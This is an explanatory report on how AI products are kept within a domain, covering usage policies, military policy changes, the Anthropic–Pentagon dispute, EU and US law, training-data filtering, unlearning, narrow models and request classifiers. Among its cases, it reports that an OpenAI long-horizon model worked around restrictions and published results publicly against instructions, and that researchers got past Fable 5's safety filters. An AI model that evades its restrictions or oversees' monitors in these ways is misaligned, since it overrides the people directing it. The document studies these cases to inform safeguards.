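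Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the hack was the company's internal AI tool. The other steps relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and Segal said none of them required an AI model.

Neither Constantin nor Landymore connects the tool to a consumer product or reports that the hackers hid instructions in something it read, so this isn't a documented case of prompt injection. The theft is better evidence of the danger of giving an AI tool broad access, since anyone who takes over an authorized user's computer may be able to use that access. It is less clear how much the tool mattered, because the hackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached the other two developers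 without AI.

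## Do usage rules and laws keep an AI product within its domain?

Permissions in an agent's software limit which accounts and machines it can reach. Companies and governments also limit what people may use a model for through usage policies, contracts and statutes. How well these rules work depends mostly on who can change them and whether anyone would notice a breach. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the rules also have to bind people who have their own copy.

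### OpenAI's early reviews

When OpenAI opened GPT-3, a predecessor of the models in ChatGPT, to outside developers in 2020, it kept the weights and ran the model itself. Developers had to describe their app and get OpenAI's approval before launch, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who broke its rules. In 2021 it cut off Jason Rohrer, a game designer whose website, Project December, let people create chatbots that imitated anyone, including the dead. The Register reported that OpenAI wanted Rohrer to monitor conversations and stop users from creating their own bots, and that he refused.

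OpenAI dropped these reviews in March 2023, saying that better automated monitoring had made this possible. Both methods can miss misuse. Reviewers judge a developer's description of a product, so a developer could describe a homework helper and then use the model to write scam emails. Monitoring covers the requests themselves, but a request to sort a list of names looks much the same whether the names belong to wedding guests or to suspects. Neither method works when the model runs on somebody else's computers.

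### Three changes to military rules

Between January 2024 and February 2025, three large developers loosened their rules on military work. The OpenAI wording below comes from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No using the service to "harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" |
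| Meta, November 2024 | No use of its Llama models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same ban, with an exception for American defence and security agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons or other technology mainly meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Human oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

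OpenAI did not announce its policy change. It told The Intercept that it wanted to make the policy clearer and to pursue some national security work. One example was a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. A spokesperson quoted by Verdict said it had not been clear whether the word "military" ruled out such projects.

That complaint is reasonable, since the old rule, read literally, also covered an army's payroll, but the new rule left a large gap. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that it could let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work didn't directly involve developing weapons. OpenAI's later role in the drone-swarm trial, turning a commander's speech into digital instructions, fits that description well. It is also unclear how much protection the old ban gave, because OpenAI declined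 in 2023 to say whether it would enforce it.

Meta publishes Llama's weights, so it relies on a licence to restrict their use. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, defended Meta's exception for US defence and national security agencies by arguing that American open models should become the world standard ahead of China's. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model to answer questions about military intelligence. Meta replied that this use was unauthorized and that one outdated model hardly mattered given China's own spending on AI. Both points may well have been right, but Meta learned of the breach only after the researchers had described their work in a paper, and it had no way to take the model back.

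Google made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the drone-footage programme that Clarifai also joined. When Google withdrew the pledge, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

All three companies gave reasons for changing their rules that a thoughtful person could accept. But the rules are hard to rely on as a safety boundary, because each company could rewrite its own without a regulator's approval, and OpenAI did so without telling its users.

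### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon now offers general-purpose AI models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors through a website called GenAI.mil. The site opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, and officials added versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

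GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September, it had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

Much of this work is low-stakes. The platform is cleared for sensitive material but not for classified material, and the Pentagon describes the ChatGPT version as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling in travel forms. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how much the models affect combat. But logistics and planning can have serious consequences, and if a rule permits "administration", somebody has to decide which tasks count as administration.

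OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) argues that people who defend the country should have the best available tools. Two years and one month earlier, the company's policy had banned military use outright.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon also wanted Anthropic's Claude on GenAI.mil, but the negotiations failed over two restrictions. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail how they failed.

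American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's policy for the military was looser than its ordinary one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove every remaining restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of these restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

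Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allows things existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

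The Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict the armed forces beyond what the law requires. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds. He argues that a company may turn down the government's business, but that it creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

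This argument has some merit, because voters can remove the politicians responsible for a war but not the head of an AI company. It is less effective against Anthropic's point about reliability. A court can decide whether an autonomous strike would be legal, but its ruling wouldn't establish how often Claude would pick the wrong target.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Three days later, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

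The courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. In Washington, a federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the other law. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

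On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

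The two rulings also describe Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit". The company could not enforce it through software, see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals court stressed the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed.

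Both descriptions can be accurate. A contract clause doesn't change how a model behaves, while a trained refusal is part of the weights and is present wherever they are installed. Anthropic could train a future Claude to refuse more, but the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it, and nobody can force them to install one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges at the May hearing worried that AI models are unpredictable. But the government had conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so the same worry applies to Gemini and ChatGPT.

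If the Pentagon had broken the contract, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor, a leak or the news. The executive who questioned the military operation raised it with a software vendor.

Anthropic's refusal also could not keep general-purpose AI out of the two uses the company opposed. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use", and he told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own agreement. The company said the deal included safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Amodei reportedly dismissed them in an internal memo as "safety theater".

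### Are they the same models?

A government AI product directly reuses a consumer product if it runs on the same weights. The clearest evidence of reuse in a high-stakes setting comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency. In 2025, the CDC was using Anthropic's general commercial model with its restrictions meant for the public, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

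The military mostly used Claude Gov rather than the public Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Claude Gov as "dedicated models" for national security, and Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says they "refuse less" when handling classified information. Neither document states whether Anthropic made them by fine-tuning the public model's weights. OpenAI calls its version for GenAI.mil a "custom ChatGPT", which could mean different weights, different filters or only different features.

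These versions very probably share at least their pre-training with the consumer ones, because training a leading model from scratch costs so much. This is an inference, since the companies haven't published the models' histories. An auditor could settle it quickly by comparing the weights or reading the training logs.

### Whisper in hospitals

A warning can do little to restrict how an AI model is used once its weights are public. OpenAI released Whisper, its speech-to-text model, in September 2022 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. The documentation recommended against using Whisper in high-risk domains, such as making decisions where errors could have serious consequences, but a company that ignored this advice did not break the licence.

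Whisper produces text one piece at a time, choosing what is likely given the sound and the words so far. This helps it cope with noise and accents, but it can also continue with plausible words when nobody is speaking. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) ran thousands of short recordings through the model, some from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said appeared in 1.7% of the transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those for other speakers. The rate was higher for people with aphasia probably because they pause more.

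The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages to be harmful, for example because they described violence or made up facts about a person. In one recording, a speaker talked about a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper's transcript added that he had killed a number of people. Competing transcription services did not invent text. OpenAI seems to have improved the model, because most of the recordings that had led Whisper to invent text in the spring of 2023 no longer did so that December.

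A rate of 1% sounds low, but a medical appointment contains many short stretches of speech. If each had a 1% chance of containing an invention, and the chances were independent, then for an appointment of 50 stretches

*chance of at least one invention = 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%*

This is only a rough guide to what happens in a clinic. The recordings were not of medical appointments, and inventions cluster around pauses.

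Hospitals adopted Whisper anyway. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a note-taking tool that Nabla had built on it. Nabla had fine-tuned the model on medical language, said it was working on the problem of invented text, and required clinicians to review and approve each note. It also deleted the original audio, citing data safety. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it leaves doctors with only their memory to check a doubtful sentence against. It also makes it much harder for a hospital or regulator to measure how often the tool invents text.

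OpenAI responded that its rules forbid certain high-stakes uses of Whisper when customers run it through OpenAI's servers, but that it had only recommendations for the public weights. A doctor reading a transcript couldn't tell whether the rules or the recommendations applied.

### Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

Laws can impose duties that don't depend on a developer's licence. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose and places the heaviest duties on the "provider", normally the company that markets the system under its own name. Those duties can pass to someone who changes the system's purpose.

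If a company sells a chatbot for writing product descriptions and a recruitment agency sets it up to rank job applicants, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then manage the risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and have the system's compliance assessed. The original company must normally cooperate and supply technical information, but it doesn't have to hand over the documentation if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. A warning like Whisper's can therefore reduce the developer's duties and leave the agency with more work to do, using less information.

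This rule applies to a company that downloads public weights and builds a high-risk product for the European market. Detecting such companies is harder, because the agency has to recognize that it has become a provider, and a rejected applicant may never suspect that a marketing chatbot was involved. Authorities can demand documents and impose fines, but they need a reason to investigate first.

The EU AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever people use the models for. Developers must document the models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of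 smaller models can skip some of the paperwork if they publish the weights, but publishing doesn't remove any of the systemic-risk duties.

These duties rarely pass to a company that adapts a model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat such a company as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its changes used more than a third of the computation used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that, so a company that does this would normally not be subject to the duties for models, though it could still be subject to those for high-risk systems.

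The EU AI Act does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company offers a system for both civilian and military work, the Act still covers the civilian use. A European army could therefore run its own version of GenAI.mil outside the Act, even if the same developer's chat assistant had to comply.

The EU has also postponed some of the law's duties. Those for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The main high-risk duties were due in August 2026 for the list of sensitive uses, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. So the recruitment agency in the example doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk duties. Legislators can weaken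 or delay a rule just as companies can, but this delay took months of public negotiation between the EU's institutions, which gave opponents time to object.

### ChatGPT Health and American device law

American law also separates wellness products from medical devices by their intended use. Software is generally a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then require evidence that it is safe and effective. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is exempt. A separate exemption covers some programs that help health professionals make decisions, but it doesn't cover direct advice to patients.

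OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps, then ask about a test result, a diet or an insurance plan. OpenAI described it as support for medical care, not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI keeps health conversations apart from other chats and doesn't use them to train its foundation models, so its data rules are stricter here than in ordinary ChatGPT.

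The boundary around medical advice is much less certain. Explaining what cholesterol is sounds like education, while telling a particular person that their chest pain can wait until Monday sounds like a medical judgement. The same model can do both, sometimes in one conversation.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested the product on cases written by doctors, varying details such as the patient's sex and race, and compared its advice with the doctors' view of how urgently each patient needed care. In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended something less urgent than going to an emergency department. Because the cases were invented, the test can't show how often real users receive bad advice, particularly since real users can add information and ask follow-up questions. But it does show that the product, however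 it is labelled, gives advice that someone's life could depend on.

The FDA can treat a product as a medical device despite a disclaimer, because it can also consider the product's design and how the company promotes it. In July 2025 it warned Whoop, a maker of fitness bands, that a feature estimating blood pressure was a medical device even though Whoop called it a wellness tool. On 6 January 2026, the day before ChatGPT Health appeared, the agency published looser guidance under which some blood-pressure features can count as wellness products. Congress didn't have to change the law for this, so the FDA can move the boundary between wellness products and medical devices more easily than the EU can amend the AI Act, though not as easily as OpenAI can edit its usage policy.

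Under medical device law, a start-up that sells a diagnostic app has the same duties whether it builds on a public model or rents one from OpenAI. But the FDA mostly relies on companies to recognize when their product is a device, and it can do little about a person who downloads a model and asks it about a rash. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against misleading health claims. It has the power to make companies delete their models, as it did in the Ever case.

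Since October 2025, OpenAI's policy has also forbidden people to use its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This clearly covers a developer who sells an automated doctor, but it is harder to say how it applies to a ChatGPT user who asks about a strange rash, because ChatGPT is built to answer such questions.

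At launch, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but people there could still ask the ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms.

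## Can a model be made capable in one domain and weak in others?

A rule against giving medical advice leaves the medical knowledge in the model. To limit the capability itself, a developer can leave medical material out of training, try to remove the knowledge afterwards, or build a small specialist model for another field. A developer can also limit use without removing the capability, by keeping a general model on its own servers behind filters that refuse some requests or send them to a weaker model.

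### Leaving material out

The strongest evidence for leaving material out of training data comes from an experiment on biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on a full set of 550 billion tokens and the others on data from which they had first filtered out text related to biological weapons.

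Their filter has two stages. The first looks for technical terms that a language model picked out from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small model trained partly on expert-labelled examples reads the rest and keeps the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped every document the first had flagged, about 8% of the total.

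They then tested the models on harmless facts that someone working on biological weapons would also need. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version in which they couldn't compare the possible answers. They showed no measurable loss in common sense, reading comprehension or the 53 non-biology subjects of a standard knowledge test. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains.

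The filtered models also resisted retraining, withstanding 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That is more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training could withstand. The retraining still took little computation, about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the bigger obstacle. The research dataset they used, with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

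Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. An agent with a search tool could find such text. This matters less if the text is easy to find, because a person could search for it too. A company that runs the model on its own servers could use this weakness by keeping a library of sensitive papers that the model can open only for approved researchers.

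### Removing knowledge afterwards

Retraining a leading model from scratch is so expensive that developers would rather remove knowledge from a finished one, which researchers call unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one of the best such methods, circuit breaking. It trains a small set of additional weights to change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. In simplified form, training reduces

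*penalty = similarity of old and new activations on dangerous text + difference between old and new activations on ordinary text*

The similarity is 1 when the two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. As training lowers the penalty, the model processes ordinary text as before, but dangerous text no longer produces the pattern that led to a useful answer.

Circuit breaking at first worked about as well as filtering, and it also stopped models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. But its effect quickly disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. This was probably because circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights and only blocked the model's usual way of retrieving it. A company could therefore undo the protection by accident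 while adapting a model to its own documents.

Using both methods gave better protection than either alone, but none of the models resisted retraining combined with information in the prompt.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot tried removing security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier. Moonshot had noticed during training that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

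Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, 33.3%. So

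*share of the gain removed = (90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%*

Removing the material took away about a sixth of the improvement. Allowing three attempts hides part of the effect, because a model can fail twice and still get credit. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would be about 54% with the material, 43% without it and 13% for Kimi K3. By that measure, removing the material took away a little over a quarter of the improvement.

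Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it. But an attacker can still download the DeepSeek model, which now scores higher.

### Why facts may be easier to withhold than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise facts because a model learns each one from a small number of documents. They contrast these facts with tendencies such as writing abusive text. In other researchers' experiments, filtering out toxic material did not reliably prevent toxic behaviour, perhaps because a model needs no special knowledge to be rude.

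Hacking seems to fall between the two. It uses some specialized facts, but it also depends on reading code and testing guesses, skills a model learns from ordinary programming. Moonshot could not have removed those skills without making the model worse at coding, one of its main selling points. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

The two experiments also differ in ways that make biology look easier to suppress than hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the hacking tasks. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data from the beginning. Moonshot's test also gave the model source code and a hint, so it was more like the biology questions that came with a summary, which the filtered models also answered well.

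Researchers could make a fairer comparison by training two coding models from scratch, one without any security material, and measuring how much their abilities differ. They could also measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the ability that Moonshot removed. Anyone can try this second test, since the weights are available on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

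### Training or pruning a specialist

A small model trained only on its intended field might never acquire dangerous skills from other fields, but some narrow skills may be very hard to learn without broader training. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated this with artificial tasks. Networks received a row of 64 zeros and ones and had to decide whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Four simple tasks used four positions each, and a hard task used all 16 of those positions.

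Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

The simple tasks helped because the network could combine their answers. If the four groups contain odd, even, odd and odd numbers of ones, the total must be odd. Without these intermediate answers, the network has to find all 16 correct positions at once. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16.

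Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. Their result therefore shows only that broad training can be necessary. Such training is more likely to matter for work that builds on many simpler skills, such as advising a patient, which takes language, arithmetic and common sense as well as medical knowledge.

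A developer could instead train a general model and then prune it, which means removing the parts the specialist doesn't need. This is hard because networks usually spread a skill over many neurons, the small units that make up a network, and use the same neuron for several skills. When Michaud and colleagues pruned a network to keep one hard task, a little retraining could often restore another they had tried to remove. They solved this in their small networks with extra training that made the network use fewer neurons.

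In one experiment, researchers took a version of Llama with about a billion weights and tried to keep only its ability to predict Python code. After some further training, removing the parts that seemed least important for Python worked about as well as removing parts at random. Their method evidently could not find a separate part of the model that handled Python.

Pruning was still a more efficient way to make a good small model than training one from scratch or distilling a larger one. But the researchers tested the pruned language models only on Python, so we don't know how much ability the models lost in other domains. A model specialized in Python would also be a poor choice for a developer worried about hacking, because programming skill is useful for hacking.

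### Claude Fable 5

Developers can filter requests instead of trying to separate skills inside a network. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. If a request appears to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or to be an attempt to distill the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic also offers selected organizations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the filters removed.

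Filters let one set of weights offer different capabilities to different customers. Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. Doing this by changing the weights would require a separate model for each group. But a filter can't make the product weaker than the substitute model that answers filtered requests, and that substitute, Opus 4.8, is itself capable.

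Anthropic set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company calls this a "safety margin", because someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only harmless material. The published figures measure different kinds of error:

| What Anthropic reported | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions in which a filter triggered, at launch | Under 5% on average |
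| Harmful single requests about cyberattacks that Fable 5 answered, in an outside partner's test | None |
| Methods that unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, found in over 1,000 hours of a public bounty programme | None |
| Attempts blocked by a new filter aimed at one known bypass | Over 99% |
| Reduction in biology requests sent to the weaker model, August 2026 | About 85% |

The first figure includes correct detections as well as false alarms, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. But most people don't ask for help with an attack, so even a low rate can mean many false alarms for every attacker. Suppose 100 of every million sessions are malicious, and the filters catch 99 of those but also trigger in 4% of the rest. They would interrupt about 40,000 harmless sessions. The problem was worse in biology, because Anthropic rerouted most biology requests at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable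 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the August change mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means.

The filters may still be breakable, even though some tests found no successful attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a general bypass in a short initial test, and Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every such bypass.

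Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's filters and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended access for everyone. It later found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter against the method and restored access on 1 July. The new filter caused more false alarms in routine coding.

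Anthropic could do this because it kept control of the weights, whereas Moonshot can't withdraw the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have downloaded. But the same control lets a company add restrictions that users don't know about. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research and then dropped the policy after a backlash.

### Should developers build only narrow AI?

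Some people want narrow AI systems to be the norm, partly for safety. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such systems may have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to understand and verify. They also point out that an AI needs a wide range of skills to operate independently in the world, so a collection of narrow tools might be easier for people to control.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A protein-prediction program like AlphaFold is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, so he would allow it. To prevent systems that combine all three, he proposes legal limits on computing power, including a cap of 10^27 calculations for training a model. That is 100 times the level at which the EU presumes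 a model poses "systemic risk", so a model below the cap could still be quite general. He would also make developers more liable for harm as their systems come closer to combining all three properties.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. Among other measures, it would limit how generally intelligent AI systems may become and require licences for powerful ones. Both plans would leave room for specialized AI and stop general systems from growing ever more capable, without banning every general-purpose model.

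The main economic objection is that general models are cheaper for each use and tend to displace specialized models. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and serves 500 fields, or $2 million per field. A specialized model that costs $20 million to train would have to be much better, or much cheaper to run, to compete. Michaud and colleagues observe that the best AI systems in any field are now general, and that companies usually make a specialized model by fine-tuning a general one.

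Anthropic tested its models on predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models did better than models built specifically for proteins, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task. Specialized models may still be useful as tools, since Mythos 5 ran dedicated protein-design programs when it worked on new drugs. But a general agent that operates many specialized tools is close to what Aguirre wants to prevent.

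Supporters of limits can reply that this is why they want a law. Companies choose general models because they are for sale, and a cap on general models that applied to everyone would make specialist models more competitive. The cap would also have to apply in China, or customers could switch to models like Kimi. It might also make good specialist models harder to build, because pruning and fine-tuning both start with a general model. Developers could still start with general models below the cap, but that would limit how good the specialist models could become.

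A narrow system can also be dangerous. A model that could only design viruses would not be general, and it might need far less computation than Aguirre's cap allows. Limits on generality would therefore have to be combined with separate rules for dangerous narrow models.

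## Does starting with low-stakes uses make later high-stakes uses safer?

A developer that can't remove a model's dangerous abilities can still choose which uses to allow first. It might offer the model for homework and recipes, fix the faults that appear, and only later sell it to hospitals or armies. Companies call this iterative deployment. It teaches developers things they couldn't learn from tests, but mostly about low-stakes uses.

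### The case for gradual release

If a developer kept its models private until one seemed ready for hospitals, patients would be the first members of the public exposed to its faults. When a homework helper has the same kind of fault, a student loses a mark and the developer can retrain the model. Gradual release also gives everyone else time to adjust. Teachers can change how they set essays, banks can learn what AI-written fraud looks like, and legislators can write rules for a product they have seen.

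In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It published larger versions over the next nine months. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes this "outsized caution" to a belief that powerful AI would arrive in a sudden jump. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it wants to learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

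Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, according to Fortune (2025). He argued that releasing the model in stages was already iterative deployment. Both sides therefore favour gradual release but disagree about the burden of proof. Brundage worried that OpenAI's account would make it normal to keep releasing models until someone had overwhelming evidence of danger.

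Real use has repeatedly revealed problems that AI companies did not expect. After two years of offering GPT-3 to outside developers, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. It had worried about political disinformation, but it also found people using the model to advertise dubious medical products.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which staff were trying out a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It once published results on a public site although it had been told to post them only internally. OpenAI's tests had not caught this behaviour.

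OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

This is good evidence that developers should use a model before they trust it. But the users were a few closely monitored staff, so it supports starting with few users more than starting with low-stakes uses such as homework help.

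### When retraining can fix mistakes

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a low-stakes setting as one where we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about how the system behaves on average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

Christiano's goal for such a setting is to keep the system's total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, within a limit:

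*total loss ≤ constant × ρ × k × √T*

ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the first of them, and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose the constant is 1, a bad decision costs at most $1, and k is 1,000. Over 100 million decisions, the limit is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, it is $100 million, or only 1 cent per decision.

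The average loss falls because the system keeps learning from the decisions it faces. It may do badly when people start asking for something new, but developers retrain it before the losses add up. Mathematicians can prove limits on this loss only for simpler kinds of learning, but Christiano expected something similar to hold for neural networks if the developer can measure well which decisions are better.

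Christiano intended this as a simpler problem for researchers to solve first, and left catastrophes for separate work. His argument doesn't extend to irreversible decisions, because a single one can do more harm than all the good the system will ever do. Retraining a model, for example, can't help a patient who has already died. The definition also requires that AI systems can't corrupt their own training or take control from people before anyone corrects them. A coding agent that edits its developer's training software might not meet that condition, even if each edit looks minor.

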